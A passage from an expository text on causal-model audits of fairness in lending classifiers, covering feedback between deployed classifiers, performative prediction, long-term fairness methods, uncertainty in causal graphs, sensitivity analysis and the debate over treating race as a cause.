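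The theorem extends to forbidden paths that run through features if at least one variable on the forbidden path, other than C itself, meets the condition or lies off the allowed path. Suppose group and income both influence where applicants live, and the bank wants to block only the effect of group on postcode. If the two influences do not interact, the bank can replace each applicant's postcode with the value expected from income alone and base the score on that. As with the repair of incoming data, the bank has to make this replacement for every new applicant, so it belongs in h when an auditor writes the classifier into the model.

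## When several classifiers are deployed or decisions feed back

So far, nothing in the lending model has depended on the loan decision, but real decisions often change the information that later decisions use. Hu and colleagues give the example of a city that allocates police with one classifier and a bank that approves loans with another. Heavier policing of an area leads to more arrests there, and the bank considers local arrest records. Because housing is racially segregated, a new policing classifier can change one group's loan prospects more than another's. An auditor who tests the bank's classifier on records from before the new policing would miss this effect.

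### The policing and lending example

Let C be race, Z1 the applicant's district, L1 the decision to patrol that district heavily, Z2 the district's arrest record and L2 the loan decision. Race influences where people live, and both race and district may have influenced past policing. District and policing determine the arrest record, which determines the loan decision. The city's new classifier, h1, uses only the district, and the bank's, h2, uses only the arrest record.

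Here is an invented example of how this can go wrong. Suppose that 20% of the advantaged group and 60% of the protected group live in the north of the city, and the rest of each group lives in the south. In the past, 52% of northern applicants and 48% of southern ones lived in heavily patrolled areas, whatever their race. A heavily patrolled area has a 50% chance of a high arrest count, and any other area has a 20% chance. The bank's classifier approves everyone from an area with a low count. On the old records, it approves 65.4% of the advantaged group and 64.9% of the protected group, a total effect of about 0.005.

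The city then deploys the classifier that best reproduces its past decisions. This classifier assigns heavy patrols to all of the north and none of the south. The bank's approval rate becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 74% in the advantaged group and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% in the protected group. Although the bank has changed nothing, the total effect of race on loans has risen to 0.12.

### One soft intervention per classifier

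The bank could wait for the new policing to produce new arrest records and then retrain. With a long chain of classifiers, this could take years. Hu and colleagues instead calculate the new distribution from the old records, treating each deployment as a soft intervention. For the loan decision this gives

P(L2 = 1 | do(c), do(h1), do(h2)) = Σ P(z1 | c) × P_h1(l1 | z1) × P(z2 | z1, l1) × P_h2(1 | z2),

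where the sum runs over districts, policing decisions and arrest records. The three properties of interventions that justified the calculation for one classifier also justify this one. Policing does not influence where people live in this model, so the first factor keeps its old value. The policing decision now follows h1, which gives the second factor. Arrests still depend on district and policing in the same way as before, so the third factor also comes from the old records. The last factor is the bank's own classifier.

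The general factorization formula, for any number n of classifiers, is

P(c, z, l | do(h1, …, hn)) = P(c) × the product of P_hk(l_k | inputs of hk) over all decisions × the product of P(z_i | pa_i) over all features.

The old records must contain every combination that the new classifiers will produce. If the police had always patrolled the north heavily, the records could not show how many arrests to expect there under light patrols.

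Hu and colleagues then choose the classifiers that

minimise R(h1) + … + R(hn), subject to −τ ≤ T(hk) ≤ τ for every k,

where R(hk) is a classifier's error rate and T(hk) is the total effect of the protected attribute on its decisions. Both refer to the distribution after all the classifiers are in use. The error rate of h2, for example, gives each arrest record the weight it will have under the new policing.

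To calculate that error rate, the researchers use the old data to determine the correct decision for a given arrest record. This works if the classifier's inputs include all the direct causes of the old decision. If the bank's officers had also considered income and h2 did not, new policing could change how income relates to arrest records, so the old relationship between arrest records and approvals might no longer hold.

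Decisions of 0 or 1 are hard to optimise, so the method replaces them with smooth approximations. The approximation for h1 enters the formulas for h2 as a multiplier, so errors might build up along the chain, but Hu and colleagues prove that they do not prevent accurate learning. As any classifier's approximate loss approaches its minimum, its true error rate approaches its own minimum, with the same bound as for a single classifier. The theorem does not cover the fairness limits, so users have to try several limits on the approximate effect to find one that keeps the true effect within bounds.

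### Separate, serial and joint training

The experiments compare three ways of training the classifiers:

- **Separate training** fits each classifier to the original records, as if the others would never be deployed.
- **Serial training** follows the causal order. It fits h1, calculates the distribution that h1 will produce, and fits h2 to that distribution.
- **Joint training** fits all the classifiers at once, so it can adjust h1 to help h2.

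Serial training would suit the city and the bank better, because the bank only needs to know the city's classifier, while joint training would require the two organisations to agree on a common objective.

The first dataset contains 10,000 synthetic records from a causal graph with five variables. The second comes from the Adult census data, with age as the protected attribute, type of employer as the first "decision" and income as the second. Neither is really a decision an institution makes about a person, so the Adult experiment tests the calculations more than it tests a realistic use.

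To imitate deployment, the researchers applied h1 to test records and used the causal graph to regenerate everything that depends on h1's decisions, including the correct labels for h2. They then tested h2 on the regenerated records. The limit on the total effect was 0.05, except for h2 on Adult, where it was 0.10. The results for h2 were as follows.

| Training | Synthetic: total effect | Synthetic: accuracy | Adult: total effect | Adult: accuracy |
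|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 0.13 | 90.0% | 0.23 | 77.1% |
| Separate | 0.09 | 77.1% | 0.17 | 73.3% |
| Serial | 0.03 | 84.2% | 0.10 | 68.9% |
| Joint | 0.03 | 82.1% | 0.10 | 69.4% |

The separately trained classifiers met the limits in training, with effects of 0.04 on the synthetic data and 0.10 on Adult. After the first classifier changed the data, the second no longer met them. On the synthetic data, serial training was also more accurate than separate training. One possible reason is that a fair first classifier passes on less discrimination, so the second needs less correction than one would estimate from the original records.

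The researchers also tried many combinations of limits on the synthetic data and kept the pairs of classifiers that looked fair in training. In 71.43% of the separately trained pairs, the second classifier broke the limit after deployment, even when they reused the training records to rule out sampling error. None of the serial or joint pairs did. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, which may have been small, since 5 out of 7 is 71.43%.

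The test records came from the same causal graph that serial and joint training used, so the experiments show that the method works when the graph is right, but not what happens when it is wrong. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues raised this point and also thought that assuming independent unobserved factors was too strong for real applications. Another weakness is that the first classifier on Adult was only about 56% accurate even without a fairness limit, so it is a poor model of a system that anyone would deploy.

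Joint training did no better than serial training, which the researchers put down to the small scale of the problem.

### Decisions that change the next round of applicants

A bank's decisions can also affect its own later decisions. Suppose a loan improves an applicant's chance of having a high income a year later, and these chances are the same for both groups in the lending population.

| Chance of a high income next year | With a loan | Without a loan |
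|---|---|---|
| High income this year | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Low income this year | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The lending classifier approves only high earners. After a year of its decisions, 69.5% of the advantaged group and 44% of the protected group have a high income, so the gap between the groups falls from 30 percentage points to 25.5. The officers, who favour protected applicants, would have reduced it to 21.3 points.

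If these rates continued indefinitely, the classifier's total effect would shrink towards 0, because two thirds of each group would eventually have a high income. The officers' total effect would go from 0 to about −0.16. By this measure, the classifier would look more discriminatory than the officers on the first day but less discriminatory decades later.

When decisions feed back, income influences the loan decision and the decision influences income, but a causal graph cannot contain a cycle. A time-lagged graph avoids the cycle by including a separate copy of each changing variable for every time step. Arrows run from this year's income and decision to next year's income, never backward in time. Deploying a classifier means replacing the decision equation at every step.

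Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, use such a graph to define two kinds of fairness. Short-term fairness limits the direct effect of group membership on each decision, together with any effect through features that cannot justify the decision. Long-term fairness limits the effect on the final decision through earlier features and decisions. With two steps, the final approval rate for this second measure is

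Σ P(z1 | c) × P_h(l1 | z1, c-) × P(z2 | z1, l1) × P_h(L2 = 1 | z2, c-),

where subscripts now stand for time steps. The researchers calculate it for c+ and for c- and take the difference. The classifier itself receives c- in both cases, which excludes the direct effect. In the lending example, the short-term effect is 0 in both years, and the long-term effect in the second year is 0.695 − 0.44 = 0.255.

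### Performative prediction

A classifier's predictions are performative when they influence the data later used to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate then makes default more likely.

For a model with parameters θ, they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. They note that readers familiar with causality can think of D(θ) as the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters. If the model is a classifier that makes the decisions, this is the distribution that M_h describes. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own distribution:

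PR(θ) = E[loss(θ)] over data from D(θ).

Minimising this directly is difficult because changing θ also changes the data. The usual response in practice is to retrain on the latest data, deploy the new model and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation:

θ_next = the θ that minimises E[loss(θ)] over data from D(θ_current).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. A stable model is the best one for that data, but another model might do better on the data its own deployment would produce.

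One of their examples, retold here with loans and specific numbers, shows the difference. Half of all borrowers have a high income. If every borrower had a score of 0.50, 70% of high earners would repay. Each extra 0.01 on a high earner's score raises the repayment rate by 0.2 percentage points, perhaps through a lower interest rate, and the opposite happens to low earners. A bank that first scores high earners at 0.70 finds that 74% repay. After it raises the score to 0.74, 74.8% repay, and with further retraining the score settles at 0.75.

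For high earners, the score with the lowest performative risk (measured by squared error) is about 0.83, although only 77% of them repay when given that score. The bank gains from this exaggeration because more extreme scores make repayment easier to predict. For low earners, the same exaggeration lowers scores and increases defaults. Minimizing performative risk therefore makes predictions more accurate but does not necessarily benefit the people being scored.

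### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least γ, and its gradient must change by at most β per unit change in the model or the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever εβ/γ is below 1.

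If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Every retrained model then mispredicts the data it produces, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Hu and Zhang invert the fraction in the condition, printing it as ε < β/γ, and repeat the error in their own theorem. Since β is never smaller than γ, the printed condition can hold in cases where retraining can diverge. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the original condition, ε < γ/β. With the fraction corrected, Hu and Zhang's theorem requires 2mc(T − 1) < γ/β, where T is the number of time steps, m is the largest distance between two feature values and c measures how strongly decisions change the features. This requirement becomes harder to meet as T grows.

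Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a problem that has no stable model.

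Deployment can also undo some kinds of fairness without any change in who applies. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, study predictions of whether loan applicants will own a home. In their example, 30% of low-income applicants would become homeowners without a loan and 81% with one. If lenders approve 30% of these applicants, a prediction that they will not own a home is correct for 55% of them in both groups. If lenders then respond to the predictions by approving 80% of the low-income applicants in one group, the same prediction is correct for only 29% of them. Such a change can violate criteria that depend on outcomes, such as equalized odds, but it does not affect the difference in the rate of positive predictions, which does not depend on outcomes.

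### Training for long-term fairness

Hu and Zhang train one classifier for all time steps, using repeated risk minimisation to reduce the sum of penalties for inaccuracy, long-term unfairness and short-term unfairness. They use the causal model to simulate the applicants that each version of the classifier would produce, so a bank would need to deploy only the final version. If the bank retrained in the ordinary way, it would have to deploy each version and wait for the results.

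The experiment tested the method on 5,000 simulated applicants over five steps. In the simulation, repaying a loan improved an applicant's finances and defaulting harmed them. The comparison methods treated the data from all five steps as a single fixed dataset. One was an ordinary logistic regression, another aimed for demographic parity (equal approval rates in both groups), and a third aimed for equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay).

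| Method | Long-term effect, step 1 | Long-term effect, step 5 | Short-term effect, step 5 | Accuracy, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.058 | 0.340 | 0.174 | 91.7% |
| Demographic parity | 0.180 | 0.481 | 0.232 | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.080 | 0.352 | 0.020 | 81.4% |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 69.2% |

The standard fairness constraints did not stop the long-term effect from growing, and it was worse under demographic parity than with no constraint. Part of the growth probably comes from the simulation itself, in which one group's finances improve by 1.0 at every step and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides. Hu and Zhang's method offset this difference, but its accuracy fell from 80.1% at the first step to 69.2% at the last. Results were similar over four steps that began with real credit card data from Taiwan. The long-term effect under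 their method ended at 0.003, compared with 0.295 to 0.433 under the other methods, and accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 81% to 84%.

Training used the same rule for updating applicants' finances as the simulation did. A real bank would have to estimate this rule, and Hu and Zhang acknowledge that a causal graph learned from data may introduce further errors.

### Learning the feedback from data

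Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, remove the need to know the update rule. They first train a classifier to imitate the recorded decisions. They then train a generative network, structured to follow the causal graph, to produce realistic histories of applicants. Finally, they replace the imitation classifier inside the network with a new classifier and improve the new one in small steps, generating new histories after each step.

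They also measure long-term fairness by the applicants' features instead of the decisions, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average change in feature values that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. For an income that is either high or low, this is the difference between the groups' shares of high-income applicants, which is 0.30 in the first year of the lending example and 0.255 in the second. When the distance is small, any group-blind score that changes gradually with the features will have a similar average in both groups. This is not guaranteed for a cut-off on a continuous feature, because a tiny change near the cut-off can reverse the decision.

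Long-term fairness can conflict with equal treatment in the present. In the lending example, some of the influence of group membership on later features does not pass through the bank's decisions, because people with high incomes tend to keep them. To offset this influence, the bank would have to favour the protected group. In one year, a rule that ignores group membership can reduce the income gap to 16.5 points at best, and only by approving all low earners and refusing all high earners. Even if the bank approved every applicant from the protected group and no one else, the gap would still be 6.5 points. The researchers therefore let the user choose how much weight to give each aim.

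On one synthetic dataset and one based on the Taiwan data, each with 10,000 people and ten steps, the new method was about as fair as the 2022 method or fairer, even though the researchers had given the older method the true update rules. Methods with standard fairness constraints were more accurate, but their unfairness did not clearly decline. The training and test histories came from the same generative network, so any mistake in the network would affect both and go undetected.

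### What the bank adds to the gap

The gap between groups can narrow for reasons other than the bank's decisions. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, compare what each group gains under a decision rule with what it would gain if the bank approved nobody. They divide the difference between the groups' gains into the immediate effect of the bank's decisions, the delayed effect of those decisions through later features, and a remainder that would exist without any approvals.

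The lending example has no delayed effect over one year. If the bank approved nobody, the income gap would fall from 30 points to 22.5. The classifier's loans raise the share of high earners by 7 points in the advantaged group and 4 points in the protected group, so the gap falls 3 points less, to 25.5.

Lear and Zhang connect this immediate effect to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have equal chances of approval. The lending classifier satisfies it because both the benefit and the decision depend only on income. Benefit fairness can be compatible with removing the immediate effect even when the groups' features differ, though Lear and Zhang describe the two as incompatible in that case. If the bank approved every high earner and half of the low earners, it would satisfy benefit fairness and add 10 points to the share of high earners in each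 group.

They trained decision rules by reinforcement learning, which improves a rule by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. In three simulated lending settings, their rules left a smaller difference in gains than three existing methods did. Adding a penalty for violations of benefit fairness tended to lower the bank's profit.

### Missing applicants and missing outcomes

People who expect a refusal may stop applying. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia* that earlier work, including Hu and Zhang's, leaves this out. In their lending simulator, based on the Adult data, a group applies more often when it is wealthier and when more of its recent applications have succeeded. They trained lending rules that take this response into account and ran them for 3,000 episodes of 200 decision rounds each.

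| Aim of the lending rule | Final wealth gap between men and women | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 46.5 | 4.9 |

The equal-opportunity rule soon approved men and women at nearly the same rate. But men started out wealthier and applied four times as often, so they received four times as many loans per person. Fewer and fewer women applied, even though the rule met its target among applicants. The size of this effect depends on how the researchers modelled the decision to apply.

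Retraining is also harder when the outcomes of refused applicants are missing, a problem called selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on accepted applicants can lead to a model as far as possible from the stable one, even when the model does not influence the population. They propose training for the worst case within upper and lower bounds on the repayment rate of refused applicants. Each retrained model is closer to the one that complete data would give when the bounds are narrower and fewer applicants are refused. In a lending simulation with a fairness penalty, their method performed almost as well as retraining with every applicant's outcome.

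## Checking the assumptions behind the result

A figure calculated in M_h describes the bank's real lending only if M_h matches that lending. The bank built h, so it knows that equation exactly, but it has to assume the rest: that the arrows between the other variables are correct, that no hidden factor influences both group and income, that new applicants resemble past ones, and that staff apply h unaltered. The calculation still produces a figure if one of these assumptions fails, so the auditor has to check them separately.

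### What discovery algorithms can and cannot settle

Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph from data. PC, one of the oldest, starts with a line between every two variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent, either outright or among people with the same values of some other variables, and then finds the direction of some of the remaining lines. Several graphs usually fit the data equally well. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent among people with the same value of B. No amount of data can distinguish these three graphs, so the algorithm leaves both lines without a direction.

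PC would draw the wrong causal graph from the lending records. The officers approved 48% of each group, so group and decision are independent, and PC deletes the line between them. But group and decision are related among applicants with the same income, a pattern PC treats as the sign of a common effect. It would therefore report that group membership and the loan decision both influence income, and that group membership has no influence on the decision. The error comes from an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. An auditor who suspects that officers offset one disparity with another cannot rely on this assumption.

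M_h requires less causal discovery, because the auditor can read the arrows into the decision from h. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, proved that this also works when the rest of the graph is only partly known. If a graph with some undirected lines correctly describes the group and the features, it remains correct after the analyst adds the prediction with an arrow from every other variable, and the addition introduces no new uncertainty.

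That can still change the verdict. Suppose C is citizenship, the two groups are the same size, and the country grants citizenship more readily to people with high incomes. The arrow then runs from income to group. Intervening on group would not change anyone's income, so 55% of people would have a high income under both do(c+) and do(c-).

| Direction of the arrow | Officers' total effect | Classifier's total effect |
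|---|---|---|
| Group → income | 0 | 0.30 |
| Income → group | −0.13 | 0 |

Both rows use the same records and the same classifier. With one arrow reversed, the classifier no longer appears to discriminate, and the officers' decisions, which had appeared balanced, appear to favor the protected group. Background knowledge settles the arrow's direction when C is sex or race, since income doesn't affect either. It is less help with attributes such as religion, disability or marital status.

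Leaving out an arrow can be just as serious. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) created 10,000 synthetic credit applicants using published totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority, and built in a direct penalty for women. They measured the share of applicants whose decision would change if gender changed along forbidden paths only. With the correct graph, the share was 0.430. Adding an arrow that did not belong in the graph barely changed it, to 0.445. Omitting the arrow from gender to the decision hid the discrimination, because the share fell to 0.012, about the same as in data without the penalty. An auditor with access to h can avoid this particular omission by changing the stated gender and checking whether the output changes.

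### Reporting a range when the graph is uncertain

Different algorithms often return different graphs. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the Adult census data. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. GES, which searches for the graph with the best statistical score, found the direct arrow from sex but no path from race. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found a fully directed path to income from marital status but none from race, sex or age. *Causal Humility* warns against treating a missing path as proof of no influence, since a path can be missing because of the method or because the data omit the variables that carry it.

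The choice of graph can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 299 patients with heart failure. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percentage points in a graph drawn with a medical expert and +3.2 points in one found by the FCI algorithm. Neither estimate differs clearly from 0, so the reversal may be chance. The differences between the graphs are clearer. The most successful algorithm recovered only 10 of the expert's 27 links. In FCI's graph, every feature but one changed from lying on a path between gender and death to causing spurious association, the same problem as with citizenship. The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard, because it reflects one person's judgement together with the medical literature and contains cycles,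 which these algorithms do not allow.

Grouping the features reduces the number of judgements needed. With the Standard Fairness Model, a template used in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), the analyst decides only which features the protected attribute influences and which are merely associated with it. Arrows within each set do not matter when the direct, indirect and spurious effects are each measured as a whole. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* also uses clusters, and in its simulations with 30 variables, unfairness stayed low with 5, 10 and 15 clusters.

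Another way is to repeat the audit for every plausible graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles, too many to list by hand. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect all the graphs that fit both the algorithm's output and the user's background knowledge. They then fit a causal model to each graph and report how the measured discrimination varies across them.

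The researchers tested this on 1,000 synthetic people, each with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. They measured what share of the people with a negative prediction would get a positive one if they belonged to the other group. For a logistic regression that used only the two features, the results depended heavily on the information the researchers gave the algorithm.

| Background knowledge | Share who would switch | 95% range across graphs |
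|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before both features | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

Forbidding one arrow removed the finding of discrimination and narrowed the range. A narrow range therefore shows only that the permitted graphs give similar results, not that the user was right to rule out the other graphs.

On the COMPAS data, the researchers specified that race, age and sex come first in the causal order and do not influence one another, which left 352 possible graphs. They then tested a logistic regression that did not use race as an input. Depending on the graph, 25% to 29% of the white defendants it predicted would not reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African-American. On the Adult data, the classifiers appeared not to discriminate, though with high uncertainty, until the researchers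 added a similar ordering. The results then showed clear discrimination against women, but they came from only 10 resamples. The method also assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones.

### Hidden causes of group and income

Writing the classifier h into the causal model does not remove hidden confounding between C and Z. If region influences both religion and income, part of the 0.30 measured for the lending classifier is due to region. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) notes that ignoring such a common cause can reverse the conclusion.

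The records cannot reveal a factor that nobody recorded, but an auditor can calculate how strong it would have to be. Suppose that growing up in a rich region raises the chance of a high income by a in both groups, and that the share of people from rich regions is higher by b in the advantaged group. Region then accounts for a × b of the difference in incomes. Since the classifier approves exactly the applicants with a high income, its true total effect is

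0.30 − a × b.

| Effect of region on income (a) | Group difference of 0.2 (b) | Group difference of 0.5 (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the effect would be −0.10. The auditor can compare these values with those of recorded features. If education has an a × b of 0.05, a hidden factor would need an a × b six times as large to explain the whole gap.

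This is a sensitivity analysis, which asks how far an assumption can fail before the conclusion changes. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, carried out a large one for other faults in the data:

- The recorded label may be a poor substitute for the outcome of interest, as when a company uses biased performance reviews to represent the quality of its employees.
- The data may omit part of the population, such as applicants whom the bank refused.
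- Another policy of the same organisation may affect the outcome. For example, the interest rate a bank charges changes the chance that a borrower repays.

Every realistic benchmark dataset they reviewed had at least one of these faults, and 61% had all three.

For each fault, the researchers draw a causal graph and set a limit on how large the fault can be. A program then finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure among all causal models that fit the data and stay within the limit. The program needs only each person's group, label and prediction. The researchers applied it to 14 datasets, training logistic regressions, decision trees and naïve Bayes classifiers to satisfy six fairness criteria on each.

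Small faults often made the result meaningless. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, a classifier trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds could violate that criterion by as much as the measure allows. Measures of how often positive or negative predictions are right were the most fragile. The difference in positive rates was the most robust. It does not use the label, so only missing people can affect it, and their effect is small in the lending example. If 5% of each group is missing, the true difference lies between 0.95 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.235 and 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.335.

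Extra assumptions can make the bounds much narrower. In the COMPAS data, some people who reoffend are never caught. If the chance of being caught depends on race but on nothing else that affects the prediction, the false negative rate in the records equals the true one no matter how many reoffenders go uncaught. Fawkes and colleagues point out that an unrealistic assumption of this kind gives a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

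Their study did not vary a hidden cause of group and features, but Kareem and Çeliktaş did, on a small scale. They added a hidden factor of increasing strength to the synthetic data that included the direct penalty and recalculated the harm each time. At the greatest strength they tried, 1.5, the lower end of the 95% interval for the harm was still 0.21, well above their limit of 0.05. But they do not relate a strength of 1.5 to anything familiar, such as a difference between regions, so a reader cannot judge whether a real factor could exceed it.

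### New applicants and missing ones

The bank can check whether new applicants resemble past ones by comparing each group's incomes in new and old applications, without waiting for outcomes. If the share with a high income rises from 70% to 75% in one group and falls from 40% to 35% in the other, the classifier's total effect rises to 0.40 even though the classifier hasn't changed. Recalculating the effect is easy because only P(z | c) has changed.

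A change in who applies is harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people in the protected group used to apply and the classifier approved the 400 with a high income. Half of the other 600 now expect a refusal and stay away. The approval rate rises from 40% to 400/700, or 57%, and the gap with the advantaged group falls from 30 points to 13, even though no more people get loans. Fawkes and colleagues therefore ask auditors to state a reference population, which might be the people who apply or everyone who could reasonably want to. Comparing applicants with the surrounding population would reveal the 300 who stayed away.

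Applicants may also learn the rule and adapt. If the cut-off for a high income is $50,000, an unusual number of applications just above that figure suggests that people are adjusting what they report. If they are, h itself has changed the income equation in M_h. The bank can verify incomes and audit again or, if the adjustment continues, use a model with feedback.

The records may also contain only people whom an earlier decision admitted. Measuring the total effect does not require labels, but it requires the features of everyone who applied. Suppose the bank kept files only on the people its officers approved. Of these borrowers, 87.5% in the advantaged group and 62.5% in the protected group have a high income. An auditor who treated them as the whole population would calculate a total effect of 0.25 instead of 0.30.

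With outcomes such as repayment, selection can create an association between variables that are otherwise unrelated. Loftus and colleagues compare two explanations that both fit police records in which, among people the police stopped, one racial group more often carried drugs. In the first, race influences drug possession but not whom the police stop. In the second, race is unrelated to drug possession, but the police stop people either because of their race or because of some unrecorded factor linked to drugs. When the police stop someone from the group they seldom stop, it is then usually because of the unrecorded factor, so the people stopped from that group carry drugs more often than others who were stopped.

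Only outside knowledge or an experiment can distinguish between causal models that fit the data equally well. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them would default. Without such an experiment, the bank can only put bounds on how many refused applicants would have repaid. Repayment also depends on interest rates, so a new pricing policy can invalidate old repayment records even if the applicants and the classifier stay the same.

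### Human overrides and other departures from h

The calculation also assumes that applicants receive the decision that h outputs. To check this, the bank has to record both h's output and the final decision. The identity for error bias, with h's output in place of the officers' labels, then gives the effect of any overrides.

| Overrides, as a share of the whole group | Advantaged group (c+) | Protected group (c-) |
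|---|---|---|
| Refusal changed to approval | 4% | 1% |
| Approval changed to refusal | 1% | 3% |
| Net change | +3% | −2% |

After the staff change some decisions, approval rates become 73% and 38%, and the gap grows from 30 points to 35. An auditor who knows only the share of decisions the staff changed, 5% in one group and 4% in the other, can still conclude that the gap moved by at most 9 points.

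The deployed software itself can also differ from the audited classifier. An engineer may install a new version or change the cut-off, or the software may fill in missing incomes in a way the auditor did not test. The auditor could detect such changes by running stored applications through the audited version of h and comparing the outputs with the recorded recommendations.

### Whether group membership can be a cause

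A more fundamental objection concerns do(C) itself. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking about Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2018) that race is not a treatment that can vary while everything else about a person stays fixed. To imagine the same applicant with a different race, an analyst has to reduce race to outward signs such as skin colour or a name. On her view, race is a social category defined partly by its members' position in society, so a comparison that removes that position removes most of race.

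Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal model is modular, meaning that an intervention can change one equation and leave the others intact. Drawing an arrow from C to Z therefore assumes that group and income are separate things and that group influences income. If low pay for certain kinds of work is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, sex and pay are related more like a whole and its parts, and no intervention could change one and leave the other's equation intact.

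Loftus and colleagues offer a modest reading of the counterfactual "had this person's race been different", as a comparison of two hypothetical people who share the same background factors but differ in race. The equations state the analyst's assumptions about how unfairness arises, and others can criticise those assumptions. This reading answers the objection that nobody could change a person's race, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because the analyst still has to decide which background factors two people of different races could share.

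Another reply treats the perceived attribute as the cause. Experiments that put different names on identical résumés do this, since they change what an employer believes about an applicant. This is even clearer for a classifier, because the stated group is a field that an auditor can edit. Kohler-Hausmann's point about outward signs still applies to the interpretation, because a name affects employers only through what they associate with the group. The reply also covers only the direct effect. The effect through income would involve how teachers, employers and landlords perceived a person over many years, and no experiment could vary all of those perceptions together.

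Fawkes and colleagues mention that the analyst can drop the causal claim by using group membership as an index, with a separate model for each group. An arrow leaving C then means only that the variable it points to is distributed differently in the two groups.

Much of the earlier analysis still holds, because the objection concerns interventions on C and not on the decision process. A bank can replace its officers with a classifier, so the claim that this changes approval rates from 48% in each group to 70% in one and 40% in the other is causal in the ordinary sense, regardless of what kind of thing race or sex is.

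| Result for the lending classifier | What it requires | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.30 in approval rates | Each applicant's recorded group | Yes |
| Error bias of 0.30 | Recorded groups and the officers' decisions | Yes |
| No change when only the stated group changes | An input that the auditor can edit | Yes, as a fact about h |
| Effect of 0.30 through income | Group and income as separate things | Only as a comparison of two income distributions |
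| 30% of applicants would get a different decision in the other group | The income each person would have had in the other group | No |

The sampling bounds and the two-phase method for removing the gap also remain valid despite the objection, since both concern approval rates, but counterfactual fairness does not. Someone who accepts the objection can still call the gap unjust, but has to argue from the history and meaning of the groups instead of from a causal effect.

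### Evidence requirements for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination. The systems must also log events automatically. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the Act does not require these logs to be tamper-evident, and argues that records someone could have altered are not evidence. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

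None of these duties requires a causal model. For audits that use one, Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card, with six parts: the claim and its context, the graph or graphs, the assumptions and known omissions, the stability of the result across alternatives, its status, and the action taken. The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and applies to one claim rather than the whole graph. They also insist that failing to find discrimination under one graph does not show that a system is fair. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors or managers understand the cards or act on them.

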